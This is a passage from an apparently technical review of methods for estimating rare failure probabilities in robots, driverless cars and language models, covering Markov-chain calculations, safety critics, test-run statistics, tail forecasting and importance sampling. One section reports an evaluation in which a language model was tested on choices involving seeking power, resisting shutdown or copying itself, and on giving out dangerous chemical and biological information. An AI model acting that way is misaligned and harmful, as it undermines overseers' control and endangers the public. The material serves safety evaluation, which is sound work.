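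Rare failures can also cause a solver to stop too early. For an unlimited horizon, a simple program repeats the recursion until no value changes by more than a set tolerance. With a tolerance of one in a million, it would stop after the second pass in the three-state example and report a failure probability of one in ten million, when the true answer is 1. Solving the equations directly avoids this error, as does computing lower and upper bounds and continuing until they meet.

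### The long-run hazard as an eigenvalue

A horizon of 10 million steps takes 10 million passes of the recursion. A shortcut starts by removing the failed state from the transition matrix, which leaves a smaller matrix Q with the rows (0.999, 0.001) and (0.9999, 0). Multiplying by Q moves the surviving runs forward one step and drops those that fail.

After enough steps, the share of survivors in each state settles to a fixed value. These shares form the quasi-stationary distribution. In the three-state example, one survivor in 1,001 is in a near-miss. Once the shares settle, every step multiplies the number of survivors by the same factor, the largest eigenvalue of Q. The long-run hazard is 1 minus that eigenvalue.

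The eigenvalues of Q are the solutions of

λ² − 0.999λ − 0.0009999 = 0

which are 0.9999999001 and −0.0009999. The hazard is therefore 0.0000000999, or one in 10,010,000. The chance of surviving T steps is almost exactly 0.9999999001^T, so a horizon of ten billion steps takes no more work than one of a thousand.

The second eigenvalue determines how quickly the hazard settles. Here, any departure from the fixed pattern shrinks about a thousandfold at each step. The first section's example of a language-model agent, with clean, contaminated and failed states, settles more slowly. If a contaminated run has a 25% chance of recovering at each step, the eigenvalues are 0.9954 and 0.675, so the long-run hazard is 0.46% per step. A developer who tested only the first five steps would measure an average hazard of 0.22% per step, because most runs would still be clean.

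### Solving for rare failures with short runs

If the transition probabilities are unknown, an analyst can estimate them from short runs and solve the same equations with the estimates. *The surprising efficiency of temporal difference learning for rare event prediction* (Cheng and Weare, 2024) shows that this can need far less data than waiting for failures.

In the three-state example, suppose the analyst can start the system in either operating state. A million single steps from a near-miss would include about 100 failures, and 100,000 single steps from normal would include about 100 near-misses. These 1.1 million steps would estimate the hazard to within about 14%. Ordinary runs would need about 50 failures for the same precision, which would take 500 million steps.

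Cheng and Weare tested the method on chains of 20, 40 and 80 states arranged in a line. A run tends to stay near the middle, and the average time to escape to either end grows exponentially with the length of the line. But each move to a neighbouring state has a probability of at least 13%, so no single step along the way is rare. The data needed for a given relative accuracy grew more slowly than the cube of the number of states, while for ordinary sampling it grew exponentially.

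The researchers prove the cubic limit under conditions that this chain meets. The short runs must start in every state reasonably often, steps of moderate probability must connect all the states, and long jumps must be very unlikely. When they instead drew the starting states from where the chain naturally spends its time, the error again grew exponentially. With 80 states, the data usually gave equations with no solution.

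The method therefore works best for failures that build up over many ordinary steps, such as a gradual drift towards a wall. If a software agent had a one in ten million chance of deleting a database at each step, with no warning state beforehand, cutting the runs into pieces would not make the risk any easier to estimate.

### Safety critics

When a system has too many states to list, a neural network can replace the table of failure probabilities. This network, called a safety critic, is trained to predict failure from the current state, and sometimes also from the agent's next action.

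Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, trained a safety critic for a simulated four-legged robot. They labelled each recorded state by whether the robot fell within the next 25 time steps (half a second), and trained several networks to predict the label. The critic averages the networks' predictions, giving more weight to the more pessimistic ones.

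Rare failures give such a critic little to learn from. In the three-state example, a critic that always predicted survival would be right about 99.99% of 1,000-step episodes. The shortage worsens as the policy improves, because new safe data push old failures out of a limited memory. In *Handling Long-Term Safety and Uncertainty in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Günster, Liu and colleagues (2024) therefore kept failures in a separate store and drew part of every training batch from it. Ju and colleagues did the same with a fixed ratio of safe to unsafe examples.

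Oversampling examples from before failures helps the critic recognise danger but distorts its probabilities. Suppose a critic for the three-state example learned from batches in which half of the examples came before a failure. It would estimate the chance of failing within 1,000 steps at 50% from the normal state and 67% from a near-miss, instead of 0.01% and 0.02%. It would still rank the two states correctly, which may be enough for an alarm, but anyone who wants the risk itself has to correct for the oversampling.

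Longer horizons are harder to learn. Ju and colleagues found that a critic with a 50-step horizon tended to do worse than one with a 25-step horizon, especially when the robot was pushed more often. The longer-horizon critic was more prone to overfitting and to overestimating risk in unfamiliar conditions. An hour contains 7,200 half-second windows, so a robot with a 1% chance of falling in an hour has an average risk of about 1.4 in a million per window. The experiments tested whether the critic kept the robot upright, which requires far less precision than estimating a risk that small.

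### How errors build up with the horizon

Labels are available only once the outcome is known. The alternative is bootstrapping, in which the training algorithm adjusts the prediction for each state towards the prediction for the next one. This works with fragments of runs, but it also passes errors from one state's prediction to another's. If the network's fit adds an error of up to ε at each step of the recursion, the error after n steps can reach nε. To estimate the 1,000-step risk in the three-state example to within 10%, ε would have to be about one in 100 million if all the errors had the same sign.

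Bootstrapping one step at a time is also slow, because each update carries information about a failure back by only one step. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead looks ahead a random number of steps and records the worst safety reading on the way. It uses the critic's prediction for the last state only some of the time, and less often the further ahead that state is. On simulated and real humanoid robots, this gave more accurate predictions than one-step updates. However, the method predicts the worst future safety reading rather than a probability.

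Runs that end without a failure cause a different error. *Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) trains a network to estimate the chance of surviving for a random time, 100 steps on average, using only a signal of whether the run failed. If a run reaches its limit of 1,000 steps before the random time is up, the training procedure counts it as a survival. With a small constant hazard, this would understate the risk by about 10%. If the average time were 10,000 steps and the runs stayed the same, the network's estimate would be only about 5% of the true risk.

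### Adding the remaining time to the state

In *Physics-informed RL for Maximal Safety Probability Estimation*, Hoshino and Nakahira (2024) try to estimate long-run risk from short runs that contain few failures.

The first obstacle is that reinforcement learning adds up rewards, while survival is a product of scores, one per step, each 1 if the system is safe and 0 if it is not. The product is 1 only if every step was safe, so its average over many runs estimates the chance of survival. Taking the logarithm of that chance turns it into a sum but doesn't solve the problem, because each term is then the logarithm of the chance of surviving a step given survival so far, which depends on more than the present state.

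Hoshino and Nakahira add just one variable to the state, the time remaining. A run ends when it fails or when time runs out, and it earns a reward of 1 only if it is still safe at the last step. The expected total reward then equals the probability of survival, which standard algorithms can learn without discounting. A single network covers every horizon up to the longest.

The second idea uses the system's equations of motion. For a system with one variable x, the chance v of surviving for a further time τ satisfies

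∂v/∂τ = f ∂v/∂x + ½σ² ∂²v/∂x²

where f is the average speed of x and σ is the strength of the noise. This is the recursion again, with time steps shrunk to zero. The left side is how fast the chance of survival changes as the horizon grows. The right side depends only on how that chance varies between neighbouring states. Two further conditions hold at the boundaries: v is 1 inside the safe region when no time remains, and 0 at the region's edge.

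During training, the algorithm picks random states and horizons, including ones that no run has reached, and penalises the network wherever it violates the equation or the boundary conditions. This spreads risk information from the edge of the safe region to unsampled states, and from short horizons to longer ones.

### The two-dimensional test

The test system has two variables and an unstable balance point, and it fails if the second variable leaves the range from −1 to 1. To estimate the chance of the system running for 2.0 time units without failing, Hoshino and Nakahira trained networks on runs of 2.0, 1.5 and 1.0 time units, with and without the equation. They repeated each experiment eight times and compared the estimates with direct simulations from 100 starting points.

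Without the equation, shorter runs caused fewer failures during training but made the estimates less accurate. With it, the estimates stayed accurate even when the runs lasted only half the horizon. The equation also helped the algorithm find a safe policy, which an ordinary algorithm given only the final reward of 0 or 1 often failed to do. Adding the equation worked about as well as giving the agent a hand-designed bonus for staying away from the edge.

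Training became unstable when the penalty for violating the equation was too heavy, so the researchers lowered its weight from 0.01 to 0.005 for runs of 1.5 time units and to 0.003 for runs of 1.0. As a result, the equation constrained the networks least when they had to extrapolate furthest.

Another limitation is that the method estimates the chance of survival under the safest possible policy, while a safety assessor would want the chance under the policy being assessed. A policy trained for some other purpose may be much riskier. However, the conversion to a sum of rewards works for any fixed policy, as does a version of the equation that uses that policy's actions.

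The test is weak evidence about rare failures because the researchers only doubled the horizon and measured the average squared error over the whole region. A network could score well on that measure while misestimating a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 100.

### Later versions and more variables

*Autonomous Drifting Based on Maximal Safety Probability Learning* (Hoshino, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to lane keeping and to controlled skids at racing speed. Hoshino and Nakahira (2026) examine why training can go wrong.

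In principle, the equation and boundary conditions determine the answer without any runs. The 2026 paper tested this on a one-variable problem with a known solution, the chance of reaching a target within two time units. Of ten networks trained on the equation alone, six collapsed to nearly trivial solutions, though their measured violations of the equation and boundary conditions were no larger than those of the four that succeeded. This can happen because a function that is zero almost everywhere and rises suddenly at the target satisfies the equation at nearly every sampled point.

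Comparing the networks with actual runs revealed the failures. The researchers therefore trained on runs first and then gradually added the equation. All ten networks trained this way succeeded, with errors similar to those of the four successful networks trained on the equation alone.

Their larger test was a simulated car that had to reach a controlled skid without spinning or leaving the road. The problem has eight variables, including the remaining time. Ordinary networks trained in two different ways had average squared errors of 0.0657 and 0.0636, and adding the equation lowered the error to 0.0586. The improvement came mainly in states far from the car's usual path, and the ordinary networks were more accurate near it. Even the best result has a typical error of about 24 percentage points. Training was again delicate, and the researchers used an AI coding agent to adjust the weights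 between stages.

*Neural Spline Operators for Risk Quantification in Stochastic Systems* (Wang, Romagnoli and colleagues, 2025) reports a much smaller error in 14 dimensions. The researchers modelled seven connected weights on springs, and their estimates of the chance of staying safe differed from those of 10,000 simulated runs by 0.0074 on average. Once trained, the network took 56 seconds, compared with 77 minutes for the simulations. But the system's motion splits into seven independent patterns of vibration, and the researchers defined safety separately for each, so the network only had to solve two-variable problems, whose answers they multiplied together. Few robots' motion can be separated this way, and an error of 0.0074 is still large enough to hide a failure probability of one in 10,000.

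### When short runs are enough

Short runs can support a long-run estimate if the recorded state includes everything that affects future risk, the runs cover all the states that matter, and the transition probabilities stay the same throughout the deployment. Extrapolating a measured hazard also requires runs long enough for the hazard to settle.

A failure that builds up slowly can violate all of these conditions. Suppose a robot's joint passes through 100 stages of wear before it breaks and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of moving to the next stage at each step, so it lasts 100,000 steps on average. In a 1,000-step test, a new joint moves through about one stage, and its chance of breaking is below 10⁻¹⁵⁰. A million such tests would show no failures, yet about half of all joints would break within 100,000 steps and practically all within 150,000.

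Short runs are enough if engineers can measure the wear and start tests with joints at every stage of wear. They would find that each stage lasts about 1,000 steps, and adding up the stages gives the right lifetime. If the recorded state leaves out wear, a new joint and a nearly broken one look identical, and no number of short tests on new joints will reveal the problem. An equation of motion that leaves out wear has the same defect.

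The eigenvalue shortcut fails here too, even with a perfect model. The largest eigenvalue is 0.999, which would imply a hazard of one in 1,000 per step from the start and a 63% chance of breaking within the first 1,000 steps. But a worn joint never becomes new again, so that hazard applies only to the rare joints that far outlive the rest.

*Fractional Risk Analysis of Stochastic Systems with Jumps and Memory* (2026) extends the equation to systems that jump suddenly or whose movement depends on their history. Its network had a relative error of about 1% on systems similar to the two-variable ones it was trained on. The analyst still has to know what form the memory takes. Nobody has such an equation for a software agent that gradually fills its notes with errors over several weeks, and a test that starts with empty notes leaves out the effect of those accumulated errors.

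## What ordinary test runs can show, and extrapolating beyond them

Unlike the methods described so far, ordinary sampling doesn't need a model of the system, or even a record of every state that matters. The tester runs the unmodified policy many times and counts the failures. This works for a robot, a car or a language-model agent, but measuring rare failures takes very many runs.

### How many runs an estimate needs

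Suppose each run fails with probability p, independently of the others, and x out of n runs fail. The natural estimate of p is x/n. If a failed run scores 1 and a safe run scores 0, the score of one run has a variance of p(1 − p), and the average of n runs has a variance of p(1 − p)/n. Taking the square root and dividing by p gives the relative error:

relative error = √((1 − p)/(np))

When the failure probability p is small, the relative error of an estimate from n runs is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. The precision therefore depends on how many failures the tester sees. With 100 failures the relative error is about 10%, and with four it is about 50%, however many runs it took to get them.

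In the three-state example, a 1,000-step episode fails with probability 0.0000998, so it takes about a million episodes to estimate the risk to within 10%. With 10,000 episodes, the relative error is 100%, and the most likely results are no failures and one failure, each with a 37% chance.

### What a clean test rules out

A test without failures gives an estimate of zero, which is too low for any system that can fail. An upper limit is more useful. If the failure probability is p, then n runs in a row are clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this equal to 5%:

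(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

A system with a higher failure probability would have failed at least once in more than 95% of such tests. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.99% only increases the 3 to 9.2.

After 10,000 episodes of the three-state example without a failure, the developer can say with 95% confidence that at most 3 episodes in 10,000 fail. This limit is correct, and only three times the true rate of 1 in 10,000. But a deployment of a million episodes should still produce about 100 failures, and the limit allows for up to 300.

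The table shows how quickly the requirements grow. The last column assumes that each run takes 100 seconds, as a 1,000-step episode would at ten steps a second, and that the tester does one run at a time.

| Failure probability per run | Clean runs needed to show it is no higher (95% confidence) | Runs needed to estimate it to within 10% | Time for the clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 100,000 | 3.5 days |
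| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 million | 5 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 10 million | 11 months |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 100 million | 9.5 years |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 1 billion | 95 years |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million | 10 billion | 950 years |
| 1 in a billion | 3 billion | 100 billion | 9,500 years |

A system whose risk is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing such a test. One that is ten times safer passes 74% of the time, so a developer needs the risk to be well below the limit to expect a test with no failures. If the test produces failures, the 3 in the formula rises to 4.7 for one failure, 6.3 for two and 7.8 for three.

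Long deployments require far more testing. To show with 95% confidence that a deployment of N runs has at most a 1% chance of any failure, the tester needs about 300N test runs without a failure. These figures all assume that the test runs are independent and resemble the deployment.

### Driverless cars

For some systems, the test runs come from deployment. In the RAND report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to prove their safety this way. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013.

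| What the miles should show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries |
|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles |
| An improvement of 20% on human drivers (with an 80% chance of detecting it) | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles |

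A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the shortest of the distances for deaths and about 500 years to cover the longest. Stricter targets require even more driving. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021) puts the human rate of fatal accidents at no more than one per 250 million kilometres and limits automated cars to between a twentieth and a thousandth of that rate. A test with no fatal accidents would then have to cover between 15 billion and 750 billion kilometres.

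Real fleets have now reached the first of these distances. In September 2026, Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, published a comparison with human drivers covering 271.3 million driverless miles through June. The counts below are calculated from the published percentage reductions.

| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance | Relative error of Waymo's rate |
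|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 7% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 11% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 58% |

This exposure is enough to estimate the rate of injury crashes well. Waymo had 0.67 per million miles, 82% below the 3.77 for human drivers. The estimate for serious crashes is imprecise, because three crashes would be unsurprising for any true average between about 0.6 and 8.8. But even 8.8 is far below the human figure of 58, so Waymo's rate is still clearly lower.

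Waymo considers its 271.3 million miles too few for a statistical comparison of deaths and does not report deaths separately. According to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), the American death rate has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014, so average driving would have caused three or four deaths over that distance. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, landed in the path of another car and died. If that were the only death in Waymo's record, the 95% upper limit would be 4.7 deaths, or 1.7 per 100 million miles, which is above the national average. That average is only a rough benchmark, since it includes freeways and rural roads.

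Proving a large improvement takes less driving than proving the 20% improvement in Kalra and Paddock's example, but their formula becomes unreliable for large improvements. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that such estimates use a Gaussian distribution, which is inaccurate for small numbers of crashes. For an 80% reduction in deaths, the formula gives 177 million miles, which cannot be right because even a record with no deaths needs 275 million. An exact calculation gives about 580 million miles with no more than two deaths, roughly twice what Waymo has driven.

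Evidence from before the road test can also reduce the test distance required, though the reduction is only as trustworthy as that evidence. In one example in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), including such evidence in a Bayesian analysis reduces the distance from 275 million miles to 69 million.

An independent study of about 50 million driverless miles by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) supports Waymo's findings on injuries. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people usually report to the police. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* gives the reduction in injury crashes as 81%. In Austin, where the sample was small, the overall crash rate was 4% higher than for human drivers.

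These figures combine miles from all of Waymo's software releases, so they don't describe one fixed policy. Waymo pools the miles because splitting them by release would leave too few crashes in each group. An estimate of the newest release's risk alone would have to rely on the miles driven since it came out, plus any assumptions about how similar it is to older releases.

The measured failure rate also depends on what counts as a failure. Understanding AI reviewed 78 Waymo crashes that caused an injury or an airbag deployment, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. Waymo's driving may have contributed to only a handful, too few to measure the rate of such errors well. In one of these, in October 2025, a Waymo stopped in a freeway lane, and an SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Nothing touched the Waymo,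 and the company's comparison excludes such crashes to match how police count vehicles.

### Using how close each run came to failure

Counting failures treats every safe run alike, whether a robot barely wobbled or almost fell. Extreme-value statistics uses the size of the near-misses to estimate how often worse events would happen.

Suppose a walking robot fails if it tilts more than 29 degrees. In 1,000 episodes, one in 10 includes a tilt of more than 11 degrees, one in 100 a tilt of more than 14, and one in 1,000 a tilt of more than 17. Each extra 3 degrees makes the tilt ten times rarer. If that pattern continues, the robot will fail in one episode in 10 million. Ordinary sampling would need 30 million episodes without a failure to support the same claim.

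The answer is sensitive to this pattern. If each tenfold drop took 3.5 degrees instead of 3 beyond that point, the robot would fail in one episode in 2.7 million. If the robot's feet began to slip at 20 degrees, large tilts could be far more common than either figure implies.

A theorem gives some justification for extending such patterns. If the distribution of the largest of many independent values settles into a fixed shape after rescaling, that shape must belong to one of three families. One covers quantities with a finite maximum, and another covers heavy tails, where very extreme values are fairly common. The third, the Gumbel family, covers many distributions in between, including the Gaussian. For a Gumbel-type tail, the chance of exceeding a high level falls roughly exponentially as the level rises, as in the robot example. The theorem does not determine which family a given system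 belongs to, or how far into the tail the data must reach before the pattern appears.

### Forecasting rare responses from language models

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, apply this idea to language models. A developer may test a model on a thousand queries and then deploy it to answer billions. The aim is to predict from the test how the model will respond to the riskiest queries in deployment.

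The researchers start with the elicitation probability of each query, the chance that one randomly sampled answer shows the unwanted behaviour. A model may refuse a harmful request in every test and still have a one in a million chance of answering it. The researchers could calculate the chance of a specific harmful sentence directly from the probabilities the model assigns to each word, without waiting for the sentence to appear.

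The forecast then takes four steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test. For each one, find the share S of queries that score at least as high.
3. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b. The slope a is negative, because higher scores are rarer.
4. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n. The highest score should be about ψ = −(log n + b)/a, which converts back to a probability of exp(−e^(−ψ)). (The paper's printed formula has the wrong sign for b.)

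This means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the logarithm of the highest elicitation probability by the same fraction. Suppose the highest probability is 10⁻¹² among 100 queries and 10⁻⁸ among 1,000. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from −12 to −8. Two more tenfold increases would bring it to about −3.6, so the riskiest of 100,000 queries should produce the behaviour about once in 3,600 attempts.

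Extrapolation magnifies small errors in the test. If the top query in 1,000 had a probability of 10⁻⁸·⁵ instead, the forecast for 100,000 queries would be about five times lower.

The same line also forecasts the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, and the chance that at least one of n queries gets a harmful answer. The second forecast uses the accumulation formula from the first section, with queries in place of time steps, and is the closest of the forecasts to a long-run failure probability.

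### How accurate the forecasts were

The first set of experiments tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both, all from 2024, on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological topics. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each chemical or topic. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to make forecasts, then compared the forecasts with what happened on up to 90,000 others.

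The second set covered misaligned actions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option involved seeking power, resisting shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. The researchers varied the system prompt, meaning the standing instructions that a developer gives a model. They generated about 100,000 of these prompts, for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine.

The table gives the average error as a factor, so 10 means the forecast was typically ten times too high or too low. The comparison method fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

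| Forecast | Line through the top ten | Bell curve through all |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful information: highest elicitation probability | 47 | 235 |
| Harmful information: share of queries above a threshold | 6 | 4,500 |
| Harmful information: chance of at least one harmful answer | 19 | 330 |
| Misaligned actions: highest elicitation probability | 1.1 | 1.3 |

The bell curve does badly because the many ordinary queries determine its shape, and they reveal little about the extremes.

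For harmful information, 72% of the forecasts of the highest probability were within a factor of ten of the truth. The average error was a factor of 47, so the remaining forecasts were off by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve, so its errors were more often on the cautious side. With 900 test queries and 90,000 deployment queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten.

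The small errors for misaligned actions make the estimates look more accurate than they are, because some system prompts in the test had already produced the action. When no prompt in the test had made the model more than 50% likely to choose the action, the average error in the estimated probability was 0.14, compared with 0.18 for the bell curve.

The forecasts for at least one harmful answer extrapolated furthest, from 1,000 queries to 500,000. Their average error grew only from a factor of 14 at 10,000 queries to a factor of 23 at 500,000. However, the larger deployments drew repeatedly from the same 100,000 queries, so they could not include any query missing from that pool. No experiment extrapolated by more than about three orders of magnitude, and going from a thousand queries to a billion would require six.

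The probability of one specific sentence also understates the risk, since a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku and looked for a keyword anywhere in them. The forecasts were off by a factor of 1.5 on average, but they extended to only 10,000 queries. For an agent that carries out long tasks, each answer would be a complete run, so repeated sampling would take far more computation.

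### Interpolating between a safe model and a less safe one

Another way to extrapolate uses a version of the model with less safety training, in which the failure is common. Developers often have such a version. In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) mix it with the real model, find the failure rate in mixtures where failures are frequent enough to measure, and extrapolate the trend to the real model.

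The mixture combines Qwen 3 4B, a small open model, with a copy altered so that it rarely refuses requests. Before choosing each word, a language model gives every candidate a score, called a logit. The mixture averages the two models' logits, with a weight of α on the original and 1 − α on the altered copy. It behaves like the altered copy at α = 0 and like the original at α = 1.

The procedure starts near the original model and lowers α in steps of 0.05, with ten runs at each step, until the mixture complies with a harmful request at least half the time. It then raises α again, with up to 100 runs per step, and stops when the mixture never complies at a step. It fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extends it to α = 1. For example, if the rate is 10% at α = 0.4 and 1% at α = 0.6, the line predicts 0.01% for the original model.

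The last points before the stop are noisy because they may rest on one or two harmful answers. They also tend to be too high. At a true rate of 1%, a batch of 100 runs has a 37% chance of producing no harmful answers, and the procedure then discards it. The remaining batches have an average rate of about 1.6%.

Pernice and Aranguri tested the method on harmful requests that the original model had refused 100 times out of 100. The task was to identify which of these requests the model would answer at least once in 100,000 runs. The method matched ordinary sampling with up to 30 times fewer runs, and it beat importance sampling (explained in the next section).

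This test measures only whether the method ranks requests correctly. A method that overstated every probability a hundredfold would get the same score, so the result is good evidence that the method can find the riskiest requests but much weaker evidence that its estimated rates are accurate. The method is also narrower in scope than Jones and colleagues' forecasts, because it estimates the risk of one given request or test procedure, not how risk grows as new queries arrive.

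### When a new kind of failure breaks the forecast

The 3/n limit holds for every kind of failure, including kinds nobody has thought of, if the test resembles deployment. The two extrapolation methods give sharper numbers because they also assume that failures in the unseen tail follow the same pattern as the data.

Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary of Jones and colleagues' work, compares the forecast to predicting the temperature deep in a lake from measurements at a few shallow depths. The comparison also shows how extrapolation can fail, because many lakes have a layer where the temperature drops sharply, and that layer may lie just below the deepest measurement.

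Jones and colleagues assume that the highest scores have a Gumbel-type tail and that the ten largest already show its slope. They expect this shape partly by analogy with the way language models improve during training, and their evidence for it is that the forecasts worked. Suppose that one query in 10 million contains an odd phrase that makes the model give a harmful answer half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of including one. Even if the fitted line described all the other queries perfectly, a deployment of 100 million queries would produce about five harmful answers that it did not predict. Attackers who adapt their queries to the model could cause the same problem much sooner.

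Model interpolation assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate keeps falling in a straight line all the way to the real model. A second cause of failure can break this assumption even if it affects every mixture. In the example with a predicted rate of 0.01%, suppose every mixture also fails in 0.1% of runs for an unrelated reason. Where the rate is 10% or 1%, the extra 0.1% is too small to notice, but at α = 1 it makes the true rate 11 times the forecast. Safety training can also create a failure, such as an agent that deletes harmless files because it misclassifies them as dangerous. If the less safe version never does this, testing the mixtures that fail often will not reveal it.

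Neither kind of extrapolation is possible in the three-state example. Every episode starts in the same state with the same risk, and every near-miss is equally close to failure, so there is no variation in risk or severity to extrapolate from.

Jones and colleagues suggest measuring the largest elicitation probabilities during deployment and updating the forecast as queries arrive. This would detect a tail that grows faster than expected, but it would not warn of the odd phrase in advance, because the first query containing it would already have an even chance of getting a harmful answer.

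## Importance sampling of rare failures

When failures are rare, nearly all ordinary test runs end safely and add little to the estimate. Importance sampling changes the process so that it fails often, then weights each run to correct for the change. To calculate the weights, the analyst must know how likely each altered event was in the original process, so the method mostly suits simulators, and systems such as language models that output the probabilities of their own choices.

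### The estimator and its weights

Let p(τ) be the probability of a run τ in the original process, and q(τ) its probability in the altered process, or proposal. Let f(τ) be 1 if the run fails and 0 if it does not. Summing over all possible runs,

P(failure) = Σ p(τ) f(τ) = Σ q(τ) × [p(τ)/q(τ)] × f(τ)

The last expression is an average over runs drawn from the proposal, in which a failing run scores its weight, w(τ) = p(τ)/q(τ), and a safe run scores 0. The analyst therefore draws n runs from the proposal and calculates

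estimate = (1/n) × Σ w(τᵢ) f(τᵢ)

Each term in this sum has expected value P(failure), so the estimate is unbiased for any number of runs and any proposal that can produce every failing run the original process can produce. If the proposal cannot produce some of those runs, the estimate is too low on average by their total probability.

The probability of a run is the product of the probabilities of its steps, so the weight is a product of ratios, one per step. In a simulator, the proposal usually alters only the random disturbances, such as gusts or sensor errors. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) points out that everything else then cancels from the ratio. The analyst needs the probabilities of the disturbances but no equations for how the system responds to them.

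### A thousand episodes instead of a million

Suppose the proposal for the three-state example raises the chance that a near-miss ends in failure from 0.0001 to 0.1.

| Transition | Original probability | Proposal | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal to normal | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1 |
| Normal to near-miss | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |
| Near-miss to normal | 0.9999 | 0.9 | 1.111 |
| Near-miss to failed | 0.0001 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

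An episode that fails at its first near-miss has a weight of 0.001. One that recovers from two near-misses and fails at the third has a weight of 0.001 × 1.111², or 0.00123. About 9.5% of 1,000-step episodes fail under this proposal, so 1,000 episodes contain about 95 failures, with an average weight of 0.00105. The estimate is 95 × 0.00105/1,000, or about 0.0001, which agrees with the exact answer of 0.0000998.

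This estimate uses a thousand episodes and has a relative error of 9.8%, about the same as the 10% from a million ordinary episodes.

However, the weights depend on the assumed chance of 0.0001. If the true chance were 0.0002, the same 1,000 episodes would give an estimate of half the true rate. Importance sampling requires the probabilities of single events as inputs and uses them to estimate the long-run probability, which is valuable when nobody can tell in advance which combinations of gusts will topple the robot.

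### The ideal proposal

The best proposal produces only failing runs, in proportion to their original probabilities. Every run then has a weight of exactly P(failure), so a single run gives the right answer. To generate such runs one step at a time, the analyst multiplies each transition's probability by the chance of failure after it:

q*(s′|s) = P(s′|s) × Fₙ₋₁(s′) / Fₙ(s)

Fₙ(s) is the chance of failing within n steps from state s, as in the backward calculation two sections ago. Dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Each step multiplies the weight by Fₙ(s)/Fₙ₋₁(s′), and over a run these factors cancel to leave only the chance of failure from the starting state. *Variational approach to rare event simulation using least-squares regression* (2019) identifies this tilting as Doob's h-transform, a standard tool in probability theory.

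| Steps left | Ideal chance of a near-miss from normal | Ideal chance that a near-miss ends in failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2% | 50% |
| 100 | 1.1% | 91% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% |

With 1,000 steps left, the ideal proposal only doubles the chance of a near-miss, because there is plenty of time for one to happen. With two steps left, the only way to fail is an immediate near-miss followed by a failure, so the proposal gives both probability 1.

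The formula contains F, but F for the starting state is the quantity the analyst wants to estimate. *Importance sampling of unbounded random stopping times* (2026) and *Asymptotic optimality of the cross-entropy method for Markov chain problems* (2010) both rule out sampling directly from the ideal proposal for this reason. A rough approximation of F is still useful because its errors raise the variance without biasing the estimate, as long as every possible failure keeps some probability under the proposal. *Exponential convergence of adaptive importance sampling estimators for Markov chain expectations* (2018) studies methods that use each batch of runs to improve the approximation and then build a better proposal from it.

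### Why long runs are harder

In a run of 1,000 steps, the weight is a product of up to 1,000 ratios. Each ratio averages 1 under the proposal, but its square averages more than 1. If the steps are independent, the weight's second moment (its average square) is the product of the ratios' average squares. If each of these is 1.01, the second moment after 1,000 steps is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000. Shifting the mean of a Gaussian disturbance by a tenth of its standard deviation is enough to give a factor of 1.01 per step.

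Safe runs score zero whatever their weight, so only the weights of failing runs affect the estimate. Suppose a crash depends only on the last 20 of 1,000 steps, but the proposal shifts the disturbance at every step. The 980 irrelevant shifts multiply the second moment of the scores by about 17,000, and the number of runs needed for the same precision by at least as much.

The proposal for the three-state example avoids this because it changes only what happens after a near-miss, and a 1,000-step episode contains about one. The same proposal would be useless for a deployment of 10 million steps. Its runs would fail after about 10,000 steps on average, and the latest failure among 1,000 runs would come at around step 70,000. The typical estimate would be about 1%, although the true chance of failure is 63%. The estimator is still unbiased, but most of its expected value comes from runs so rare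 under the proposal that in practice none would be sampled.

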